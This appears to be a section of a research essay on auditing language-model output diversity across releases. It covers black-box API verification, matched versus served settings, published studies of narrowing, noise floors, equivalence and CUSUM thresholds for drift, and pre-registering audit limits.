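Open-weight models can also behave differently from one hosting company to another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a service against a trusted local copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor takes one response from the service and 100 from the local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to find each token's rank among the possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and scores each response by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the two models are the same, the service's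 score is equally likely to fall at any position among the local scores, so clustering at certain positions across the prompts indicates a difference.

With this test, the researchers detected a difference in 96% and 99% of trials for Llama-3.2-3B on two commercial hosts, but in only 9% when the same model ran on another type of local processor. A simpler character-matching test flagged Mistral-7B on a third host in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply, and restoring it reduced the detection rate to 21%. Trimming spaces before scoring would prevent a similar false alarm in a diversity audit.

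Parikh's local copy of Nemotron stored the weights with 8 bits per number, a form of compression. Compression alone is unlikely to explain the 1.67-bit gap between the served and local versions, because Zhu's test barely distinguished 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B from the originals. Nemotron might be more sensitive to compression, but differences in reasoning or sampling settings are a more plausible cause. Wider sampling around the same most common answers can't fully explain the gap, because the two versions shared a most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories.

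A host may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. All eight Claude names they scanned led to one system, and the GPT and Grok names led to a single small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed both substitutions.

### Measuring as served and with matched settings

An audit can measure each generation through the public service with the provider's own settings, or give both generations the same settings. Using the provider's settings shows what users get, including any effect of a new reasoning default or system prompt, but it can't show whether the weights caused a change. Matching the settings isolates the model, though under conditions few users may encounter.

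The two designs can give different results. If a provider adds an instruction to be original but the new weights produce less varied outputs, diversity as served may stay level, and only the matched comparison reveals the loss. If the weights stay the same but the provider raises the default reasoning effort, the matched comparison shows no change, although users may be getting more conventional answers.

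For open-weight models, a good matched setup is temperature 1 with no truncation, no added system prompt, the same reasoning mode and each model's own template. For closed models, the auditor needs settings that both generations accept. *DRYLAB-Bench* requested a temperature of 0.3 wherever possible and recorded the exceptions. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but when comparing generations it could set an older model at 0.3 against a newer one at 1 and make the newer one look more varied. Newer models tend to accept fewer settings, so it is usually easier to run the old model under the new model's fixed settings. Some combinations are still impossible, since Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Sonnet 3.7, accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both.

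Rerunning the old model under the new settings also links the two designs. Suppose an audit finds these effective numbers:

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| New model | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Diversity as served fell from 5.0 to 4.0. The old model drops to 4.2 under the new settings, so the settings account for 0.8 of the fall and the new model for 0.2. If the new model can also run under the old settings, the auditor can calculate in the other order, which attributes 0.5 to each. The results differ because the settings affect the old model more than the new one. The audit should then report a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for the new model's contribution. If only three of the four measurements are possible, the audit should state which order it used.

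The auditor should do all the reruns at about the same time and through the same host, so that a change at the gateway doesn't affect only one of them. The auditor also has to confirm that requests for the old model still reach it. Google now automatically routes requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the example, if the auditor didn't notice a redirection like this, the result for the "old" model under the new settings would be 4.0 instead of 4.2, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the settings caused the entire fall.

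## What studies of real model lineages have found

Several teams have measured output diversity across successive releases of real models, and their results differ. Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues reported that recent ChatGPT releases write less varied text than earlier ones (*Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, 2026). Patel, Crossman and colleagues found that answers from different providers' models have grown more alike (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026). In the one-word census, Parikh found that diversity declined in four lineages but showed no clear trend overall. Wright and colleagues found that newer models usually make a wider range of factual claims.

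| Study | Models | What the researchers compared | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues | Successive ChatGPT models | Similarity of texts | Less varied |
| Patel and colleagues | 68 models from 12 providers, March 2023 to July 2026 | Answers from different providers | More alike |
| Parikh | 58 models in six lineages, up to autumn 2026 | One-word answers, scored against all other models | More conventional in four lineages, mixed in two |
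| Wright and colleagues | 27 models in four families, 2023 to 2025 | Factual claims about 155 topics | More varied in three families, level in one |

### Wording and grammar

Xylogiannopoulos's team applied a text similarity metric to the output of different ChatGPT models at a temperature of 1. This setting leaves a model's token probabilities unchanged, though the team describes it as an explicit request for variety. The test therefore shows how varied the models' ordinary output is, and they might produce more variety if prompted for it.

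The researchers call the decline "self-convergence", which they define as a gradual increase in similarity among texts from different ChatGPT versions. This definition doesn't cover how varied each version's own texts are. They suggest that synthetic text in the training data may explain the decline, but comparing finished releases can't test this because the releases also differ in post-training and serving settings.

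OpenAI's models showed signs of narrowing much earlier. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analysed 4,374 generated stories and found that gpt-3.5-turbo's were more generic and repetitive than those of earlier aligned OpenAI models. The model also didn't seem to adapt its stories when the prompt named a different kind of author. Gpt-3.5-turbo came out only months after ChatGPT, before AI text was common on the web, so web contamination is unlikely to explain this case.

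In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave older and newer models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. They then used a hand-built grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word. The newspaper's own paragraphs, which served as a control, hardly changed in diversity between 2023 and 2025. The newer models' output was less diverse than the older models' in constructions and, especially, in grammatical word types. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35% to 39% of the older models' output, 1% to 4% of the newer models' and about a third of the newspaper's.

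However, the older models were base models and the newer ones were instruction-tuned, so the comparison is between training stages as much as between generations. The prompts also differed between the two groups for this reason. Only Llama and Mistral appear in both groups, so this is weak evidence about any single lineage.

Changes in text length can reverse the apparent trend in word-level diversity. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared 13 models from a 2024 and a 2026 cohort. The older models tended to write short texts and scored highest on the type-token ratio, which is distinct-n for single words. The newer models wrote more and had notably larger vocabularies. An auditor could use the same texts to report a fall in diversity based on the type-token ratio or a rise based on vocabulary size.

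### Distance between providers

Patel and colleagues used two sets of prompts. The first applied the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a shoe or a hammer, to ten objects. The second was 100 open-ended user requests from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the Hivemind study. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature and top-p of 1. They sorted the 27 months in which models came out into nine successive groups. Within each group, they measured the cosine distance between answers from different providers to the same prompt, then fitted a straight line across the groups.

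| Prompts | Mean distance, earliest group | Mean distance, latest group | Slope per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Infinity-Chat | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

To keep providers with many models from dominating, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider in each group. Every slope was negative for both sets of prompts, so the direction doesn't depend on which model represents a provider. The resampling doesn't show whether the direction would hold for ten other objects. The set of providers also changed over time, since few were active in the earliest groups.

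The steeper decline may partly come from the format of the answers. For the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. Two lists of thirty uses are more likely to overlap than two lists of three, so if newer models write longer lists, their embeddings could move closer together without any loss of ideas. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and leave checks on response length to future work.

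With one answer per prompt, the study also can't show whether individual models narrowed. Yet narrowing within models would lower the distance between them. For embeddings of length 1, the expected distance between an answer from model i and one from model j is

distance = ½(wᵢ + wⱼ) + ½‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here w is the mean cosine distance between two answers from the same model, and μ is the model's average embedding. The distance between different models' answers can therefore fall because each model's own answers become more similar, because the models' average embeddings move closer together, or both.

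Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected enough answers to separate the variety within each model from the differences between models' typical answers. Across 18 recent models, with at least 30 answers per prompt, the mean embedding distance was 0.101 within models and 0.176 between them. By the formula, variety within models accounted for more than half of the distance between them. If the within-model distance dropped from 0.101 to 0.083, the between-model distance would fall by 10% even if the models' typical answers stayed just as far apart.

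For trends over time, the researchers used 15 of these models, with one release per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five open-weight families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. They measured 25 features of each text, from meaning and grammar to the use of lists. Within models, 22 features changed significantly, and on 17 of these the answers became more alike. Between models, 21 changed significantly, and on 14 of these the answers became more different. These are some of the changes in the distance between models:

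| Feature | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer contains a list | −39.8% |
| Meaning, by embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Meaning, by matching individual sentences | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Whether the answer ends with a stock phrase | +169.0% |

The embedding result agrees with that of Patel's team, but the sentence-level result is in the opposite direction. Sentence matching pairs each sentence with the most similar one in the other answer. In a test with 90 pairs of answers, it correlated better with people's judgements of shared meaning (0.61) than whole-answer embeddings did (0.42). But when one answer is much longer than the other, its extra sentences may have no good match, so the growing differences in length could explain part of the 9.6%.

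The within-model result is more relevant to an audit of one lineage, and it is the most direct evidence among these studies that recent models have narrowed. However, many of the 25 features overlap, so the 17 declines are not independent findings. The significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of model families, and only five families were studied. Model size also changed in some families. Qwen, for example, went from 14 billion parameters in 2024 and 2025 to 9 billion in 2026.

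Few of these trends have been tested on later models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) made four predictions about such models after finalizing its analysis, and two failed. Over a short interval, newer models from a single provider showed no change in how much they agreed with each other or with readers. The study treats its own trend towards convergence as only suggestive.

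### Conventional one-word answers

In Parikh's census, a lower surprisal score means more conventional answers. To test for a trend within lineages, Parikh subtracted each lineage's average before correlating scores with release order. Otherwise, many new releases from one conventional provider could look like a general decline. The correlation was −0.27, and shuffling the release order within lineages produced a correlation that strong only 4.2% of the time.

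However, release order mixes models of different tiers. Gemini's score fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro, a flagship, to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, a smaller and faster model. When Parikh compared each model only with others in its tier, the overall correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42). For flagships alone, it was −0.06.

| Lineage | Scores in bits | Correlation with release order | Same, within one tier |
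|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) to 1.13 (3.6 Flash) | −0.95 | −0.89 (Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) to 1.17 (4.5), then flat | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) to 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5-72B) to 1.20–1.57 (Qwen 3) | – | −0.70 (flagships) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5) to 1.67 (Opus 5) | −0.53 (first nine releases) | +0.40 (flagships) |
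| DeepSeek | 1.61 (v3-0324) to 3.23 (v3.2) to 1.81 (v4-pro) | no steady direction | – |

The overall correlation is weak because the lineages moved in different directions. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional even within tiers, while Claude's flagships became less conventional. Without Claude, the tier-controlled correlation is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data, so this p-value overstates the evidence.

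Claude's reversal is also only partial. Fable 5 (1.76 bits), Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) moved away from the most common answers, but Sonnet 5 (1.19), Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed close to them. An auditor comparing Opus 4.8 (1.21) with Opus 5 would find a rise of 0.46 bits, but comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5 would show a rise of only 0.14 bits.

DeepSeek's increase in output diversity mostly reflects more variation between repeated samples. When given the same question eight times, v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. The diversity gap between the two versions was 1.62 bits, but it shrank to 0.55 bits at a temperature of 0.

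In the six lineages, the decline was larger in categories where the models already agreed most. Where one answer made up at least 80% of the total, the average fell from 1.04 bits in the oldest models to 0.48 in the newest. Where the top answer made up 40% or less, it fell from 2.90 to 2.51. Answers that were already rare in the first group of categories, such as trees other than oak, therefore became rarer.

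Part of the decline may come from reasoning rather than from changes in the weights. Parikh used each service's default reasoning setting, and reasoning lowers scores by 0.56 bits on average. GPT's scores fell by 0.82 bits in total, and its early releases didn't reason before answering. The comparison group also contains many recent models, which could make other recent models look conventional, but the ranking hardly changed when Parikh gave three release periods equal weight (correlation 0.986).

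### Factual claims and research ideas

Wright and colleagues found that the effective number of claims rose in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, most sharply with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. It stayed roughly level in the Qwen family and declined in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621, about 16% below the 3,110 for web pages from a Google search. The paper reports the gap as 18.6% because it divides by GPT-5's score, which gives how far search was above GPT-5. The 3,110 is for the top 40 results. For the top 20, the team's regression implies about 2,330, which GPT-5 exceeded. Both search figures are lower bounds.

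Giving a model passages from web pages raised its score by about 657 on average. If a provider turned on web search by default between two releases, users could see a wider range of claims even if the model's own range had narrowed.

A higher effective number of claims also doesn't mean that different users get different answers. If an old model gives every user the same ten claims and a new one gives every user the same forty, the effective number rises from 10 to 40, but any two users still learn the same things as each other. Comparing models at equal coverage doesn't remove this effect, because the longer answers do contain a wider range of claims. An audit could distinguish a wider range within each answer from greater variety between answers by also measuring how many claims pairs of responses share.

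One study of research ideas offers a small counter-example to narrowing. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 2025 and 2026 releases of Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and GLM on 15 machine learning topics. When the models received only the topic, the mean cosine distance between ideas rose by 0.027. When they also received eight research papers, it hardly changed on average. Qwen's ideas became more diverse and Nemotron's became less diverse.

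Quality scores for the ideas without papers fell by 0.343 on a ten-point scale over the same period, so some of the added variety may consist of worse ideas. That evidence is weak because the scores came from a judge model whose quality ratings correlated only 0.31 with people's in a check of 20 ideas. One pair of releases per family is also too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation between releases.

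### Why the results differ

The findings conflict most clearly on OpenAI's models. Their text became less varied and their one-word answers more conventional, but their factual claims became more varied. These findings can all be true if a newer model puts more facts into each answer while phrasing its answers more uniformly and choosing the most typical example when it has to pick one.

The prompts also differ. Parikh repeated an identical question, so any variety had to come from the model's sampling. Wright's 200 prompts for each topic included different kinds of writing task, and a model that follows instructions more closely would vary its content more to suit each task. Better instruction-following could therefore raise claim diversity even if the model's answers to any single request became more repetitive.

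Qwen's results also depend on the measure. Its one-word answers became more conventional, its claims stayed about as varied, and its research ideas became more diverse between 2025 and 2026. These studies used different Qwen models and periods, so they don't establish that one model changed in all three ways at once, but they do show that a result for one kind of output doesn't reliably predict results for the others.

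Model size can create or hide a trend in any of these studies. In Wright and colleagues' regression, a medium-sized model scored about 910 without web passages, a small one 219 more and a large one 186 less. Replacing a small model with a large one of the same generation would therefore lower the predicted score by 36%. In *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which analysed 51,200 answers about climate change from 16 models, leading models were more diverse than large models of the previous generation but no more diverse than small ones, so whether the newer models look like an improvement depends on which older models they are compared with.

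A study's findings can also depend heavily on which releases it starts and ends with. Wright's data end with GPT-5 in 2025, before the Claude reversal and most of the newer models in Parikh's census. The slight decline that Patel and colleagues found on Infinity-Chat is clearest from 2025 onward, so a study that stopped in 2024 might have missed it. In the census, ending Claude's series just before Fable 5 would strengthen the overall correlation, without controlling for tier, from −0.27 to −0.43. Auditors should therefore report the score of every release, not just the difference between the first and the last.

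## Setting thresholds for drift

A fall in diversity between two releases may be too small to distinguish from noise, or easy to detect but too small to matter. An audit therefore needs one threshold for the smallest change it can detect and another for the smallest loss that matters. The auditor can measure the first, but the second is a judgement about how much narrowing is acceptable, which more data can't settle.

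With enough data, almost any difference becomes detectable. Zhu and colleagues' test can detect that a host has replaced Gemma-2-9B with a copy that has 4-bit weights, but detecting the swap doesn't show that the copy gives a narrower range of answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will differ significantly from chance.

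### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference that appears when an auditor measures the same model twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured it for safety-related behavior rather than diversity. In one test, each of 40 model configurations answered 180 questions about self-interest twice. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

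An auditor with only one set of samples can split it at random and compare the halves. Each half is smaller, so for an average score the difference between halves is about 1.4 times (√2) the difference between two full sets. Repeating the split many times is best, because a single split may happen to give an unusually small difference.

A floor based on two runs is uncertain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 right-or-wrong results changed between two runs, but a temporary gateway fault during one run would have looked the same as ordinary randomness. The number of changes ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one model's floor may not suit another.

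Back-to-back reruns also miss some of the variation between audits. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Reruns should therefore be spread over different days and sessions, as real audits are.

The smallest change that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 30 independent questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 points for Kaplan's reasoning model. With reasoning off, or with a second model that doesn't reason, answers varied more, so the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

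Comparing two releases prompt by prompt is more sensitive than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. In Parikh's census, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.94 bits (90% interval 1.70 to 2.20) and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.60 (1.41 to 1.79). The intervals overlap, but a paired test on the same 96 prompts gives p < 0.001.

### Choosing the smallest important loss

Drug regulators have a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an established one. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, they consider two limits on how much worse the new drug can be. One preserves a share of the established drug's effect, typically at least half. The other is the smallest difference that matters clinically. The trial should use the narrower limit.

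An audit could work the same way. Suppose the first release has an effective number of 8, and a model that always gives the same answer has 1. Preserving half of the difference would allow a fall to 4.5. But if users already notice a 10% loss, the audit should use the stricter limit of 7.2.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a limit use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This is a poor rule for an audit, because auditors with a smaller budget could then accept a larger loss.

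### Showing that there was no meaningful narrowing

A non-significant result doesn't show that diversity stayed the same, because the study may have had too few prompts to detect a change. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as the limit and checks whether the data rule this out. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the limits.

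An audit of narrowing usually needs only one side, because a gain in diversity doesn't count against the release. With a limit of 10%, the lower end of the 90% interval must be above −10%. The following made-up results show the possible outcomes:

| Change in effective number | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 2% | −5% to +1% | No meaningful narrowing |
| −5% | 2% | −8% to −2% | Real narrowing, but within the limit |
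| −12% | 3% | −17% to −7% | Real narrowing that may exceed the limit |
| −4% | 6% | −14% to +6% | Undetermined |

A conventional test would find no significant change in either the first or the last row, although the last is compatible with a 14% loss. The result in the second row is also common. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, found statistically significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, which is below the limit of 10.

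If s is the standard deviation of the change across prompts, m is the limit and δ is the loss that the auditor expects, the number of prompts for 80% power is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × s / (m − δ)]²

With s = 25% and m = 10%, the audit needs 39 prompts if the release has lost nothing and 79 if it has lost 3%. Lowering m to 5% raises the 39 to 155.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this formula with δ = 0 to plan two-sided equivalence tests. The formula gives these tests only about 60% power, because the result must fall far enough inside both limits. Lakens' version replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which requires 39% more prompts. For an audit that tests only for losses, 0.842 is correct.

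The auditor can also report the smallest limit that the data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the last row of the table, this would be 14%. Readers then have to decide, by their own standards, whether a possible 14% loss is acceptable.

An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 points below that of a model trained only on good advice (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). That difference would pass a 5-point limit. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower.

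### Small losses that add up

Suppose a rule allows each release to lose up to 5% of its predecessor's diversity. Ten successive losses of 3% would all pass, but together they would remove about 26% of the original diversity, because 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.74. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* that a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial, and effectiveness declines over time. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the limits at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. For a lineage of models, the equivalent is to limit the total loss since the first release.

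A third option is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to statistical software for quality control, recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. For a lineage, the auditor can calculate

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Lₜ − k)

Here Lₜ is release t's percentage loss relative to the first release, k is an allowance for small differences, and S starts at zero. The CUSUM raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The table compares the three rules on four noise-free patterns. The rules are a limit of 5% per step, a limit of 10% in total, and a CUSUM with k = 2 and h = 10. Releases are numbered from the first successor.

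| Pattern | Step limit | Total limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% loss at every release | Never | Release 4 | Release 3 |
| 1% loss at every release | Never | Release 11 | Release 7 |
| One 4% loss, then level | Never | Never | Release 6 |
| One 7% loss, then full recovery | Release 1 | Never | Never |

The step limit catches sudden losses and identifies the release responsible, but it misses every gradual one. The CUSUM gives the earliest warning of gradual decline, but it also raises an alarm for the permanent 4% loss, which is well within the 10% limit. Its alarms are therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of an important loss. Only the total limit is set directly on the loss the auditor wants to prevent. An auditor can use all three methods, as long as they specify in advance what action follows each alarm.

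An error in the baseline affects the CUSUM more than the other rules, because the formula adds it again at every release. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4%, the CUSUM above gives a false alarm about once in 70 releases, by a standard approximation. If the first release's score is 2 points too high, false alarms occur about once in 13 releases. The first release should therefore get more samples and prompts than any other.

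Thresholds may not transfer between models either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules on GPT-4o-mini for detecting drift within long conversations, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A simpler threshold detected 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 conversations without drift on Llama and 3 of 12 on Gemma.

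Frequent monitoring needs a stricter threshold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and reported a change only when its test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean. It found 37 suspected changes. A running mean helps detect sudden changes, but it would gradually follow a slow decline, so it can't replace a fixed baseline.

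### What four releases can show

With enough samples and prompts, evaluators can tell whether one release is narrower than another. To tell whether a lineage tends to narrow over time, they also need enough releases, and there may be only a few.

With only four releases, a two-sided test on the order of the diversity scores cannot reach p = 0.05, even if diversity falls at every step. If release order had nothing to do with diversity, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings of the scores would be equally likely. One of them is a perfect decline and one is a perfect rise, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

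| Releases | p for a perfect decline | p if one neighboring pair is out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

Repeated sampling makes each release's score more precise, but only to a limited extent, and it doesn't add releases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides a score's variance into a part from the model's random answers, which averaging reduces, and a part from the choice of questions, which it doesn't. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on programming tasks. This is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between tasks, so unlimited reruns would remove at most 41% of a single run's variance at the lowest correlation and 5% at the highest.

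More prompts reduce the second part of the variance and make the result less dependent on a few topics. Rewordings of a prompt help less than new prompts because their answers are correlated, so Kaplan treats each question and its six wordings as one unit when calculating uncertainty. Even 1,000 independent prompts would not help establish a trend across four releases. A regression that treated all 4,000 prompt scores as independent could give a tiny p-value, but that would be evidence only that these four models differ.

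*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has a similar problem with its unit of analysis. It tested equivalence on three runs per condition, but acknowledges that the runs reflected randomness on the server rather than independent sampling. It says comparing results across its 5,000 individual problems would be a stronger design.

Additional lineages provide more evidence about trends. If two lineages of four releases each decline at every release after the first, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible combinations of orderings, and p falls to 2/576, or 0.003. That result supports a claim only about the two lineages together, not about either one alone. The calculation also assumes that the lineages are independent, but developers train on much of the same web text and copy one another's methods.

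A single developer with four releases can still report how much diversity fell from the first to the last, with an uncertainty interval, and whether the loss exceeded the limit, but it can't conclude that the next release will probably be less diverse too.

### Several measures and groups

Testing many measures or groups raises the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated checks do. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per test. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* used for its 12 models, gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. For exploratory searches, the auditor can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

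Testing many groups also makes it harder to show that nothing narrowed. To claim that none of 20 groups lost more than the limit, the auditor needs every group to pass at the ordinary 5% level, though no correction for multiple tests is necessary. If each test has 80% power, all 20 groups would pass only about 1% of the time, even if nothing had changed. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many prompts per group. These calculations assume that the groups' results are independent.

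A single overall score avoids these problems but can hide the change. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behavior, the overall score didn't move although two of the seven clearly shifted. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. An audit should therefore report the average along with how many prompts lost diversity and how many gained it.

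A practical compromise is to set formal limits on a few main measures and treat the rest as exploratory. These should include at least one measure for the center of the distribution and one for the tail, because losing ten rare answers can lower the effective number by only 3%. A center limit might allow the modal share to rise by 5 percentage points since the first release. A tail limit might require the listed rare answers to keep at least 80% of their original combined share, and each important group of them to keep at least half of its original share. Tail limits need far larger samples, so auditors will often have to report "undetermined" for a single rare answer and draw firm conclusions only about groups.

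### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

A developer might prefer to know the risk before training several more generations. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* estimates this risk for a rare group and for its core, the most typical examples. Failure means that after six rounds of retraining, the core's share of the output is below half its share in the real data. The limit on risk in the main experiments is a 20% chance of failure. The forecast has three steps:

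1. Calculate how many rare examples the next training set is likely to contain. Each set has 128 examples, with a fixed number of new real ones and the rest from the previous model, so the probabilities follow from an exact formula.
2. Train many models for one generation on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how much rare output each model produces.
3. Combine the two into a table of probabilities for moving from one count to the next, and apply it once per round.

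In symbols,

risk = μ × P₀ × P₁ × … × P₅ × h

Here μ holds the probabilities of each starting count, each P is the table for one round, and h is the chance of failure for each final count. Despite the title, the method needs some training over several generations, because the examples for step 2 come from short pilot runs.

The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the chains of models that tested them. For nine of ten types of generator trained on points in two dimensions, the forecast risk of core failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the DDIM image-generation method, the error was 16.4 points because its output kept drifting in a way that the single-generation measurements did not capture. A separate check for such drift classified four of five new generators as stable, but only two of those four met every accuracy criterion.

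On small pictures of T-shirts and bags, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 3.1 points across four settings, compared with 10.8 for a simple forecast in which each model copies the proportions in its training data. Both forecasts put all four settings on the correct side of the 20% limit, so using the more accurate one would not have changed any decision. The method also needs recalibrating when the training process changes. When calibrated without added noise, it predicted a 9% failure risk for a setting with noise, where the actual rate was 35%.

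These tests were run under very different conditions from those of commercial language models. If bags make up 5% of the data, a training set of 128 pictures contains about three typical bags, so chance largely determines the outcome. The researchers also knew exactly how many real examples each set contained, trained every model from scratch and could do thousands of training runs. A developer of a large language model has none of these advantages, and post-training can remove rare answers in ways that the count formula doesn't cover. The definition of failure is more widely useful than the forecast, since auditors can adopt a minimum share, a fixed number of releases and an acceptable risk without using the rest of the method.

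### Who sets the limits, and when

A developer who sets its own limits has a reason to make them generous, because wide limits are cheaper to test and easier to pass. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins* raises the same concern about drug companies. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance for companies on designing non-inferiority trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). A similar division of work would be reasonable for language models. People who depend on the model, including speakers of small languages and others who rely on rare outputs, would help decide which losses matter. An independent auditor would turn their decisions into numerical limits, and the developer could comment on cost and feasibility.

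Whoever sets the limits should do so before seeing the results. Suppose the estimated loss is 7% and the 90% interval extends to a loss of 9.5%. The release would pass with a limit of 10% and fail with a limit of 9%, and both limits sound reasonable. Anyone who knows the result can choose the limit that gives the answer they prefer, perhaps without intending to.

Published studies of language models rarely set limits in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that no numerical limit had been stated in advance for any of them. Some researchers who chose their limits late say so. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-percentage-point limit at a reviewer's suggestion, after the main results had been inspected, and therefore labels that analysis exploratory. Kaplan planned around a 5-point threshold but notes that it was not formally fixed before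 the measurements.

An auditor can prevent such doubts by publishing a dated plan before the new release is available. The plan should specify the baseline, prompts, main measures, groups, limits, statistical tests and what happens if a result is undetermined. If the plan has to change, the auditor can add a dated amendment, as Singh did, and report the result under both the old and new rules.

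## When narrower output reflects better answers

A release can exceed a limit on lost diversity simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a question has one right answer. The old model gives it 60% of the time and splits the other 40% evenly between eight wrong answers. The new model is right 95% of the time and splits the remaining 5% between the same eight. The effective numbers are:

old: exp(0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 × ln 20) = exp(1.505) = 4.5

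new: exp(0.95 × ln(1/0.95) + 0.05 × ln 160) = exp(0.303) = 1.35

The effective number falls by 70% and the modal share rises by 35 percentage points, although the only valid answer has become more common.

Following instructions more closely can have the same effect. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a new set of time metaphors that contained 37 images. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but 26 of the images appeared only in responses that listed several. If later releases gave a single metaphor as asked, many of those 26 could disappear from the sample even though the models could still produce them on request.

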